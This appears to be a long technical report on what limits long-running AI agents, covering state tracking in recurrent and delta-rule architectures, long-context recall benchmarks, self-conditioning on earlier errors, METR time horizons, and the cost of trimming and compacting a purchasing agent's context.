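When nobody touches the switch, a is 1 and b is 0, so h stays the same. When somebody flips it, a is −1 and b is 1, so h goes from 0 to 1 or from 1 back to 0. h can alternate like this only if a can be negative, which is impossible if a is limited to values between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, repeated flips take h to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and ever closer to 2, until rounding makes odd and even numbers of flips indistinguishable. With a = 1 and b = 1, h equals the number of flips, which grows without limit, and a later layer still has to compute whether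 it is odd.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, extended this result from single numbers to matrices. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the state along one direction. They proved that a linear recurrent model with limited numerical precision can't follow the switch through texts of every length if all its matrices' eigenvalues are zero or positive. Most linear recurrent models at the time had this restriction, including those that used the delta rule.

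A small change removes the restriction from the delta rule. The rule's update multiplies the part of the state that lies along the key by 1 − β, which is never negative because β normally lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the range of β lets this factor reach −1, so the layer can swap two entries exactly. Suppose the state holds 10 for shelf 1 and 4 for shelf 3, and the key has 1/√2 in the first position, −1/√2 in the third and zeros elsewhere. With β = 2 and nothing new to write, the update leaves 4 for shelf 1 and 10 for shelf 3. With β = 1, it leaves 7 for both, and no later layer can recover which box was on which shelf.

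In Grazzi and colleagues' experiments, models with diagonal updates did no better than guessing on the switch problem when their eigenvalues ranged from 0 to 1. When the range extended to −1, they solved it perfectly on sequences of up to 256 steps, after training on sequences of at most 40. The researchers also trained Mamba and delta-rule models with the wider range, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. These predicted ordinary text about as well as the original versions, and the delta-rule model got better at predicting code and mathematics. The wider range seems to do little harm to general ability, at least at that size.

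Complex eigenvalues extend the same idea. Multiplying by −1 turns a number through half a circle, so two updates bring it back to where it started. A complex factor can turn it through a third of a circle, which lets a model keep a count that resets every three updates. Mamba-3, the 2026 version of Mamba, uses complex-valued updates to improve state tracking. But complex numbers give the same product in any order, so diagonal updates still can't solve the five-box problem.

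*DeltaProduct* (2025) points out that a single delta-rule layer with the doubled range can handle any sequence in which each event swaps at most two items, but needs more layers for more complicated events, such as moving three boxes round in a circle, which takes two swaps. DeltaProduct handles these events by multiplying several delta-rule updates together for each token.

The table shows what a model with a fixed number of layers can track in texts of any length, for each kind of update. The negative results for the five boxes assume the conjecture above, except where the model already fails on the switch.

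| Update | Light switch | Five boxes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | No | No | All tokens in parallel |
| Diagonal, zero or positive factors (Mamba) | No | No | All tokens in parallel |
| Diagonal, negative or complex factors | Yes | No | All tokens in parallel |
| Delta rule, β from 0 to 1 | No | No | All tokens in parallel |
| Delta rule, β from 0 to 2 | Yes | Yes, one swap per token | All tokens in parallel |
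| Nonlinear recurrence (LSTM) | Yes | Yes | One token after another |

A hybrid that uses the delta rule therefore may not track state better than a transformer. Anyone choosing one for state tracking needs to know whether its β can exceed 1, which a list of layer types does not show.

Combining Gated DeltaNet layers with standard transformer blocks may help further. Mozer and colleagues cite work from 2026 which found that the combination is more powerful than either alone, both in theory and in practice. Olmo Hybrid, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, uses this combination. However, an office can't judge from greater theoretical power how well a model will keep track of six months of orders.

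### What sequential updates cost in training

The delta rule can follow the boxes and still train in parallel because two successive swaps can be combined into one rearrangement. A computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 updates, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that the recurrence remains parallelizable because it stays linear.

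The form of the matrix determines how much computation each round takes. Merrill and colleagues tested a state-space model whose matrix could change freely with each token, and it solved the five-object task with one layer. But combining two full 128 × 128 matrices by the ordinary method takes about two million multiplications, compared with 128 for two diagonal ones. The researchers also warned that multiplying long chains of matrices may make training unstable, and they left open whether the design would work in a large language model. The delta rule is a compromise, because it changes the state in only one direction at each update.

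A conventional recurrent network, such as the LSTM, applies a nonlinear function to its state at every token. It can imitate any system with a finite number of states, but its updates generally can't be combined in advance, so the computer has to finish one token before it starts the next. To adjust the weights, it then has to work back through all the tokens in the same way. A text of a million tokens takes a million steps in each direction, compared with about 20 rounds when updates can be combined in pairs. Processors built to do thousands of calculations at once are idle for much of this time.

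Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking a state indefinitely under an arbitrary rule requires this kind of sequential training, and they suggest ways to reduce how much is needed. A developer could first train an ordinary transformer in parallel and add recurrence only at a later stage. The model could also update its state once per sentence or block of text. With an update every 100 tokens, a million-token text would need 10,000 sequential steps.

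### Three ways around the depth limit

A model may not need a new layer for each update, because it may be able to combine events in parallel instead of handling them one at a time. In the light switch example, the first layer can work out whether each pair of events leaves the switch changed, the next can combine the results from two pairs, and so on. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge this and cite proofs that about log n layers are necessary and sufficient for some problems with n events. One proof, for tracking entities, gives log n + 1 layers. With logarithms to base 2, a thousand changes would take about 11 layers and a million about 21, well within the depth of an 80-layer model.

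A proof that an architecture can perform a task shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers needed more layers for longer sequences even on an order-dependent task that a fixed number of parallel stages can solve. Grazzi and colleagues describe earlier research in which transformers could learn shortcuts for such tasks, but the shortcuts failed on unfamiliar or much longer sequences. For a role that lasts months, this failure is a more serious worry than the theoretical limit. An agent could track 50 stock movements correctly in a trial and go wrong at 500, even though its architecture has enough layers for both.

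Many situations also split into parts that a model can track separately. If the agent has 30 open orders, a delay to one does not usually affect the others, and each may change only four or five times before it arrives. The longest chain of dependent updates is then five, even if the transcript contains 150 events. Transformers can often avoid tracking by looking up the latest message about an order. This probably explains much of their success in office work, where long chains like the one in the box problem are less common than long lists of nearly independent items.

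Written reasoning is another way around the limit. When a model writes out the current arrangement, a result from its upper layers becomes text, which goes back into the lowest layer with the next token. Mozer and colleagues accept that this lets a transformer solve problems it otherwise couldn't, but object that it wastes computation and fills the context window. They point out that people work through a calculus problem in words but don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related.

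The objection is stronger for some kinds of state than for others. Writing down the intended meaning of every ambiguous word would be absurd, but recording stock levels may be reasonable. If the purchasing agent wrote a 60-token summary after each of 30 events a day, it would add 1,800 tokens to its usual daily 10,000, or 18 percent. Over 130 working days, the summaries would total 234,000 tokens and give the staff a running account that they could check and correct. For a role of this kind, that benefit may well justify the inefficiency.

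The model can also save the summary with a tool so that it survives the end of the session, but someone or something still has to track the situation and update the summary correctly. If the agent assumes that paper has arrived when it hasn't, as some agents in the vending-machine test did, the tool will store the wrong figure.

### Small models with added recurrence

Recent experiments have added recurrence to transformers and similar networks. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, come closest to testing the depth argument. They fed the output of a network's top layer back into its bottom layer at the next step, the path that a transformer lacks. If the argument is right, such a network should need fewer layers.

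The first test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto target squares in a 10 × 10 grid and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. The recurrent agents were convolutional LSTMs, which are designed for images, not transformers. With the smallest of three computing budgets, the best recurrent agent used four layers and scored higher than the best non-recurrent one, which used eight. With the largest budget, non-recurrent agents were still improving at 16 layers, while recurrent ones stopped improving after two to four.

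A recurrent agent playing Sokoban seems to carry an unfinished plan from one step to the next. It does not need to remember where the boxes are, because the whole board is visible at every step. Researchers decoded the moves that two recurrent agents were planning and found that the two-layer agent began with a less complete plan than the four-layer agent but caught up within a few steps. Recurrence can therefore preserve unfinished work as well as facts, which might also help an agent comparing suppliers over several messages.

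The same group then trained transformers on about one billion tokens of web text. With a 128-token attention window, a two-layer recurrent transformer predicted text about as well as a 16-layer non-recurrent one, at roughly the same computation per token. This fits the depth argument well, but it is still a result about efficiency, since the recurrent model matched the best non-recurrent one without clearly beating it. The recurrent model also had to process its training text one token at a time. Anokhin and colleagues think shallow layers might speed up such training, because each sequential step would take less time.

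*Tensor Memory* (Swain, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave a transformer a small three-dimensional grid of numbers as its recurrent state. The model writes to a region of the grid after each chunk of input and reads from it before the next. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, it had a perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, of 100.07, compared with 130.30 for an ordinary transformer. The model with the grid had 28.3 million parameters and the ordinary transformer 25.9 million, and both read only 512 tokens at a time.

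The artificial tasks are more informative about state. In one, the model saw a 2 × 2 patch of a hidden 8 × 8 map at each step and then had to report the value of one square. After 32 steps it was right 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for the ordinary transformer, which is about what guessing would achieve. In another, the model had to find which of 100 stored locations was nearest to an inexact query. It was right in 75 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the attention-based models. But every model failed when a ball disappeared behind an obstacle for eight frames or more.

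In the video experiment, recurrence raised accuracy at recognizing actions from 82.1 to 89.2 percent, but training took 1,331 minutes instead of 84, almost 16 times as long. Swain and colleagues identify the step-by-step updating of the grid as the bottleneck. Adding eight learned tokens to the ordinary transformer raised its accuracy to 88.3 percent with 85 minutes of training, so most of the gain was available without recurrence.

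Laird and Clark (*On Memory*, 2025) compared memory designs in a world model, a network that predicts what an agent will see next. They combined four ways of storing the past with five ways of feeding it back into a four-layer transformer. The model watched a stretch of a two-room maze and then had to reproduce it from nine opening frames and its memory. The mLSTM, a fixed-size matrix with gates that control how quickly it fades, was the best store at 10 and 20 steps. At 10 steps, its predicted images scored 0.78 for similarity to the real ones (1 means identical), compared with 0.74 for a buffer of exact past frames and 0.70 for no added memory.

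At 50 steps, the result depended on how the memory entered the transformer. When the researchers placed it in front of the input as extra tokens, the mLSTM had the largest internal prediction error of the four stores. When they added it directly to the model's activations, the mLSTM did best. A model built entirely from Mamba layers had lower internal error than the plain transformer but did not produce better images at any length. So even in one simple maze, knowing that a system has a recurrent memory is little help in predicting how well it will do.

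The mLSTM multiplies its whole matrix by a single positive number at each step. Grazzi and colleagues proved that such an update can't keep track of whether a light switch is on or off indefinitely. The mLSTM's advantage in the maze must therefore come from storing scenes well, which is closer to recall than to the tracking for which theory favours recurrence. Laird and Clark did not test whether better predictions helped an agent find its way.

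### Comparing architectures on agent work

A fair test of architectures for a sustained role would train a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model of the same size on the same data, then give them the same long job with the same tools. The nearest published experiment is much smaller. *To Infinity and Beyond*, a 2025 Apple study by Malach, Saremi and colleagues, compared Mamba and transformer models that could use tools.

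A model with a fixed amount of memory provably can't solve problems whose range of possible answers grows without limit, even if it writes out its reasoning. Once the model has read the question, everything it writes depends on its internal state. A state of b bits can take at most 2^b values, so a large enough problem has more possible answers than the model has states. Looking something up once doesn't help, for the same reason. But a model that can keep reading from and writing to an outside store can in principle solve any problem that a computer can, if its training includes suitable examples. The proof of this second result uses a simple learning method based on matching strings, which is not how developers train real networks.

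The experiments used small networks and a tool that could move a pointer along the text and read one token at a time. After training on sums of up to five digits, Mamba and an LSTM added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly, while transformers failed on numbers much longer than those in training. Mamba also learned to multiply 10-digit numbers by a single digit and then made no errors on 1,000-digit numbers. Pythia, a transformer, got 79 percent of these multiplications right at 20 digits and almost none at the greater lengths tested. Mamba's advantage was smaller in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three rods. After training on up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba runs solved 49 percent of 12-disk puzzles.

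Without interactive tools, the networks showed little or no ability to handle problems longer than those they were trained on. The limit in the proof can hardly be the reason, because the answer to a 1,000-digit sum takes only about 3,300 bits to store, far less than the state of even a modest recurrent network. The tool seems more likely to have helped by breaking the calculation into short steps that were the same at every length.

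The coding test is more like a real job. Malach and colleagues generated small programs in which a variable never reached the function that needed it, and the model had to pass it through every function in between. They fine-tuned Mamba and Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on about 100,000 records of agents solving such problems. The training programs had up to 16 functions, and both models trained on up to 8,192 tokens at a time.

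When Pythia and Mamba both learned from the records of an existing coding agent, Pythia did better on small programs, succeeding in over 90 percent of cases. On programs larger than any in training, Mamba stayed much more accurate if it had learned to work in steps, running the code, changing a few files and running it again. It failed on large programs when it had learned to print every file and then make all the changes at once, so the way an agent works can matter as much as its architecture.

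It is less clear that Mamba did better because it tracks the state of a program better. Pythia had to handle texts longer than those it was trained on, where transformers often fail because the later positions are unfamiliar. The researchers tried a standard adjustment for this, with mixed results. Developers now train transformers on far longer texts, so the gap might be much smaller with a current model. Limited memory alone does not explain Mamba's success either, because in the multiplication test, a transformer that could see only a fixed window of recent text did not get far beyond its training length.

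The study did not include hybrids, the recurrent designs that developers now release at large scale. Malach and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that there was little work on agents built from state-space models, and controlled comparisons of deployment-sized models on long agent tasks remain hard to find. An office that wants to know how well a particular model tracks its orders must therefore test it. It can take a log of real stock movements with a known final count, give the model 10, 100 and then 1,000 of them, and ask each time what is on the shelves. The office can also reorder some events that depend on each other and recalculate the correct count, to find out whether the model is following the changes or repeating the last figure it saw.

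## Setting the context length

With a million-token context window, an office's purchasing agent could work for about 100 working days before its transcript no longer fit. Until then, the harness could send either the entire transcript or only the most recent part with each request. Sending more history can make the agent's next step better or worse.

A long history may contain the supplier's account number, the manager's reason for turning down a similar chair in April, and dozens of correct order forms that the model can use as examples when filling in the next one. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its input without any change to its weights.

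The harm can take three forms. The model may fail to find an item that is in the history. Irrelevant text may distract it into making a mistake even when it has everything it needs. And if the history contains the model's own errors, it may imitate them just as it imitates the correct order forms.

### Finding an item among a million tokens

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which held the answer. The models did best when that document came near the beginning or the end, and worst when it was in the middle. In 2024, researchers at NVIDIA published RULER, a set of artificial tests in which models had to find several hidden items, trace chains of references and count words. Many models did poorly on inputs much shorter than their advertised context length. Neither study tested inputs longer than 128,000 tokens,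 and models have improved a great deal since.

Developers now often report a test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model is given a long artificial conversation containing several similar pieces of writing and has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs. A purchasing agent needs the same ability when it has to find the third of eight orders to one supplier.

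The scores below are the developers' own, as reported by The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, the magazine R&D World, the technology site AllThings.How, the software vendor CodingFleet and the programmer Simon Willison on his blog.

| Model | Shorter text | Near 1 million tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128,000 tokens) | 26.3% | R&D World |
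| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256,000) | 78.3% | AllThings.How |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256,000) | 32.2% | AllThings.How |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) | Willison |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the test has changed over time and, as R&D World points out, older scores are hard to compare with newer ones. The Decoder, for example, gives 76 percent for Opus 4.6 at a million tokens. But the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is too large to ignore. The newer model was better at fixing software faults, scoring 87.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 80.8 percent. An office that upgraded would have gotten a model that was better at programming but worse at finding things in old emails. Recall over the full transcript therefore needs retesting whenever the model changes.

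Even a high MRCR score reflects only part of what a role requires. In GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, the text is a long list of links between points. The model has to name every point that links directly to a given point, or every point reachable from it in a certain number of steps. For GPT-5.5 at a million tokens, CodingFleet lists 58.5 percent on direct links and 45.4 percent on the version with several steps. These figures come from a vendor's compilation and are rough, but they suggest that collecting and connecting many entries was much harder for that model than finding one. An agent would have to collect and connect entries if a supplier changed its bank details and the manager wanted to know which unpaid orders were affected.

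### The same step with more text around it

Researchers can't tell from a wrong answer in MRCR whether the model failed to find the right poem or was distracted by the others. To measure distraction, they need a task in which the relevant information is easy to find and only the amount of other text changes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built such a task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total was 40 and the next word was worth −15, the correct answer was 25. Because they supplied both the knowledge (the list) and the plan (the sequence of words), any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

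Five of the seven models in the main experiment got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. The models looked up numbers and added them almost perfectly when they had to do only one of the two. They made mistakes when they had to do both and keep the total up to date, which is a simple form of state tracking.

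The researchers then replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones. When these were all correct, the model needed only the word list, the latest total and the new word, and could ignore the rest. Smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. Larger models therefore seem to cope well with this kind of irrelevant text. However, a hundred short sums contain far fewer tokens than months of emails and are much more uniform.

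### Mistakes that stay in the history

The larger the share of wrong totals Sinha and colleagues put into the history, the lower the models' accuracy at turn 100. Seeing earlier errors made the models more likely to make new ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Old mistakes carried forward do not explain the drop, because an answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

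This probably has the same cause as in-context learning. After a page of bad arithmetic, more bad arithmetic is the likely continuation. That would also explain why size did not help, since larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled a long, correct history well, but still got worse as errors in the history increased.

Reasoning models behaved differently. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in front of them. Or the models may have approached each sum afresh because the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Models without this training still imitated errors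 when prompted to work step by step, so written reasoning alone was not enough to prevent the imitation.

An operator needs to know which explanation is right. If the protection comes from removing old reasoning, Kimi K3 would not have it, because that model needs all of its earlier reasoning back. The experiment used one family of models from 2025 and a task with a single correct answer at each step, so it does not show that a reasoning model would ignore five months of approvals when deciding whether to ask the manager about a chair.

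Some evidence suggests that the same effect occurs in agents. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs that other researchers had annotated for cases in which an early mistake led to more of the same. They estimated that this happened in 33 percent of failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, 48 percent in ALFWorld, a text-based household, and 20 percent in GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They acknowledge that judging whether an agent's step was correct is subjective in such tasks, so these estimates are rough.

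Telling Gemma 3 models to check their previous answers helped at first, but the checks filled their context window and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved with the same instruction and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. The researchers got better results with a simpler method, keeping only the most recent turns in the context, and performance improved as they kept fewer. For the purchasing agent, a harness could also correct a false delivery record in the transcript, so that the bad example is no longer in the model's context, and keep the original in a separate log for auditors.

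### Requests that arrive in pieces

A model can go wrong because of its own earlier text even in a very short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, starting with the general request. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each conversation ten times.

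Every model did worse when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it arrived all at once, with an average relative drop of 39 percent. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.6 to 72.6 percent on Python functions and from 93.0 to 46.0 percent on database queries. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, models kept 95.1 percent of their original performance on average, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

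The models' reliability declined more than their ability. Laban and colleagues measured a model's best performance as the 90th percentile of its ten scores for each instruction, and this fell by 16 percent on average. The gap between the 90th and the 10th percentile, their measure of unreliability, more than doubled. One successful trial of a conversational agent is therefore weak evidence that the next trial will succeed.

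Length can't be the main reason, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had the same trouble with instructions split into only two pieces. The researchers found that models often guessed the missing details, offered a full solution too early and then relied on it after the user supplied different information. A colleague might ask the purchasing agent for a chair and mention only later that it must fit under a low desk. If the agent has already proposed a chair, it may keep defending that choice.

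The reasoning models OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much here as the other models. Their replies were 33 percent longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The training that seems to stop a model from copying arithmetic errors may not stop it from sticking with a wrong guess.

Repeating the user's information only partly helped. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 percent on four tasks when it received complete instructions and 59.1 percent when the instructions came in pieces. Restating everything so far at each turn raised the lower score to 65.3 percent, and restating everything only once, at the end, raised it to 76.6 percent. Both methods left the model's earlier attempts in the transcript. A harness could instead collect the details of a request and then start a new session with all of them in one message, which is close to the condition in which the models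 did well.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability, and report that a method aimed at this gap reduces the loss considerably. The 39 percent figure from Laban and colleagues' test describes models available in early 2025 and may be out of date, but results on that test for the newest commercial models are hard to find.

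### From the accuracy of a step to the length of a job

Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal over many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t steps right in a row with probability p^t. Sinha and colleagues set this equal to a chosen success rate s and solve for t:

t = ln s / ln p

If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has a one-half chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error. That is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99 percent of steps right, and about 693 for one that gets 99.9 percent right. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can do a job ten times as long.

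The demands of a role are higher still. The purchasing agent handles 30 events a day for 130 working days, or 3,900 steps in all. To have an even chance of making no mistakes, it could err on only about one step in 5,600. For a 99 percent chance, it could err on only about one in 390,000.

The formula depends on two assumptions that real jobs break. One is that p stays constant. Suppose a model is right 99 percent of the time until its first error and 95 percent of the time afterwards, because its history now contains a bad example. At a constant 99 percent, it would make about 10 errors in 1,000 steps. With self-conditioning it makes about 46, since the first error comes after 100 steps on average and 45 more follow in the other 900. Someone who calculated p from the whole log would get 95.4 percent, and the formula would predict a run of only 15 correct steps, although half of all fresh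 starts would reach 69.

The other assumption is that a single error ruins the job. In an office, someone can cancel a wrong order, and a weekly stock count can reveal that the paper never came. If the agent makes an error in one step out of 100, but it or the staff catch nine out of ten errors in time, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the 69 steps become 693. Checks can therefore extend the length of job an agent can complete as much as a tenfold reduction in the model's error rate. They work only for errors that someone can undo, unlike a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

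### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete uses human working time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks that skilled people have also done, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time the people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the human working time at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50 percent.

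METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work or how long it takes to finish them. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. GPT-5 also does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

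By early 2026, the best models failed few of the tasks, and METR (2026) described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. With so few failures, the results depended more on how METR analysed them. In March, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

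In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

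Success rates in everyday work are lower. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents complete without human help 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of those of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real task AI can do. The two measures also cover different kinds of tasks, since METR chooses self-contained ones with clear criteria for success and OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever they are working on. But a purchasing agent's work is also full of unclear requests and missing context, so OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide to what an office should expect.

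Neither measure shows how long a model can stay in a job. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately. Six months of purchasing consists mostly of tasks that take a few minutes, well within the horizon of any recent model. But these tasks share a budget, a stockroom and a history, and an agent can handle each email competently while its knowledge of what is in the stockroom becomes steadily less accurate.

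### Training on long episodes

In ordinary training, a language model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Training on long episodes gives it that practice. The model works through a whole job in a simulated environment, a program scores the outcome, and the training algorithm makes the choices in successful episodes more likely. Since the history contains the model's own errors, the model can learn to correct or disregard them.

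*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026) describes a small version of this. The researchers split school arithmetic problems into pieces, much as Laban and colleagues had done, and trained models to update a memory as each piece arrived. Although the models trained only on these problems, the method also worked well on long texts of other kinds. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to wait while information is missing, then answer as they would have if they had received everything at once. This largely closed the performance gap between split and complete instructions in five models, including Llama-3.1-8B. *MAIGO* (2026) presents a related method in which a model learns from its own answers to a cleaned-up history.

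These conversations last a few turns, and extending the method to a role of several months is difficult. A single score at the end gives little information about which of several thousand steps deserves the credit. If an agent fails to write down an account number in week one, the omission may not cause a problem until week twenty. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the result quickly, as in mathematics and coding, and nobody can quickly check whether an agent has been a good purchasing clerk for half a year.

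Developers tend to describe in general terms how they train commercial models for long work. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to bring "only the context that matters" into its outputs. A buyer would also want to know how long the training episodes were, whether they ran across several sessions and whether the histories contained errors. Moonshot AI says it trained K3 with earlier reasoning left in the transcript, which is more useful because an operator can then give the model the same kind of history.

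### Comparing lengths on the job itself

The best way to choose a context length is to try several on the job itself, as Backlund and Petersson did with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens in their vending-machine test. The office could replay the same weeks of real purchasing with limits such as 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and one million tokens, keeping the model, tools and standing instructions the same. It should run each version several times, since a single good result may be luck. It should also score the last weeks separately, because the longer limits make no difference until the transcript is long enough to fill them.

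If the agent does worse with a longer window, three small tests can help find the cause. The office can ask for the supplier's account number to see whether the agent finds it. It can also give the agent a decision with only the records it needs, then with the whole transcript. If the agent decides correctly only in the short version but can quote the relevant records from the long one, the extra text is probably distracting it. Finally, the office can correct the agent's past mistakes in a copy of the transcript and run the next step again, where an improvement would suggest self-conditioning.

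When two context lengths work equally well, cost is a reason to choose the shorter one. At Moonshot AI's cached price, 30 daily requests to K3 cost $4.50 a day with a 500,000-token history and $0.45 with a 50,000-token one.

A short window did best in the running-total task because the latest total summed up everything before it. A purchasing agent that keeps a reliable stock log is in nearly the same position when it needs to know what is in the cupboard. But a 30,000-token window holds only three days of the agent's work, so it may not include the spending limit, the account number or the order for paper that has not arrived. The harness then has to put these details back into the model's input, either from stored records or through compaction, which replaces the older transcript with a summary.

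## Keeping records outside the model

When a transcript outgrows the context window, or an operator keeps the window short, the harness has to save what the agent will need later and supply it at the right moment. Li, Tian and Zhou, in *Data Management for Agentic Memory*, a tutorial that treats the task as a database problem, divide it into writing, managing and reading. If M_t is the store of records at step t and x_t is the latest conversation and tool activity, the write and read steps are:

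M'_t = M_t ⊕ W(M_t, x_t)

R_t = R(M_t, q_t)

The operation W extracts information worth keeping, ⊕ adds it to the store or revises existing records, and R fetches the records that match a query q_t. A separate management process merges, corrects and deletes records.

The comparison between such a system and an operating system comes from MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2023. An operating system lets a computer run programs that need more memory than it has by moving data between main memory and a disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and an outside store as the disk. When the window is nearly full, the harness warns the model, which can then save important details by calling a function. The harness removes older messages, leaves a summary in the window and keeps the originals where the model can search for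 them.

The analogy with virtual memory fails when the data needed is not in memory. If a program tries to read data that is on disk, the processor detects this and the operating system fetches the data automatically. A language model gets no such signal when it needs an account number that has left its context window. Either the model has to detect that something is missing and look for it, or the harness has to supply it in advance.

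### Trimming old text

The simplest method, trimming, leaves the oldest messages out of the next request. It saves nothing, so the model can't read those messages again unless the harness also keeps a log. Trimming typically fails by dropping an instruction. If the office manager stated the 200-dollar limit in an ordinary message, that message would soon drop out of a short context window, and the purchasing agent would have no sign that a limit had existed.

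A more selective version removes only the results of old tool calls and leaves a record that the agent made them. Isabella He demonstrated this in *Context engineering* (2026), an Anthropic guide, with an agent that read eight artificial review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. Without trimming, the context reached 335,279 tokens, about 96 percent of it article text. Clearing old results reduced the peak to 173,137. The harness was supposed to start clearing at 30,000 tokens, but the context stayed far above that because the settings protected the four latest results, which were whole articles. After the first clearing, the agent submitted two empty notes before it wrote a proper one, though a single run can't show whether the clearing caused this.

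Clearing a result does no lasting harm if the tool can fetch the same result again. The purchasing agent can look up an order again, but a supplier's web page may show a different price next week.

Trimming the history greatly reduces how much the model has to read. Suppose an agent works for 2,000 turns and each turn adds 500 tokens. If the harness replays the whole history every time, the model reads 500n tokens on turn n, for a total of 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 2,000), or about 1.0 billion. With a 30,000-token window, it reads at most 60 million tokens over the same 2,000 turns.

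Those totals ignore caching, which changes the comparison. Removing the oldest message makes the provider reprocess everything after it, because cached text is reusable only up to the first change. The table uses Moonshot AI's prices for Kimi K3 ($3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 when cached) and assumes the cache never expires between turns.

| What the harness sends | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
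|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history | 1,000 million | $3,000 | $303 |
| The latest 30,000 tokens, dropping one old turn at a time | 59 million | $177 | $175 |
| Up to 30,000 tokens, cutting back to 15,000 each time it reaches that | 45 million | $135 | $19 |

With caching, dropping one turn at a time costs more than half as much as replaying everything, although it reads only 6 percent as many tokens. Large, infrequent cuts are far cheaper, and Anthropic's interface has a setting for the minimum number of tokens to clear at once. An agent that waits days between turns will cost closer to the uncached price, since the cache will usually have expired.

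### Compaction

Compaction needs an extra model call to write the summary. It needs no separate read step because the summary stays in the context window. The most common failure is that the summary omits a detail or changes its meaning.

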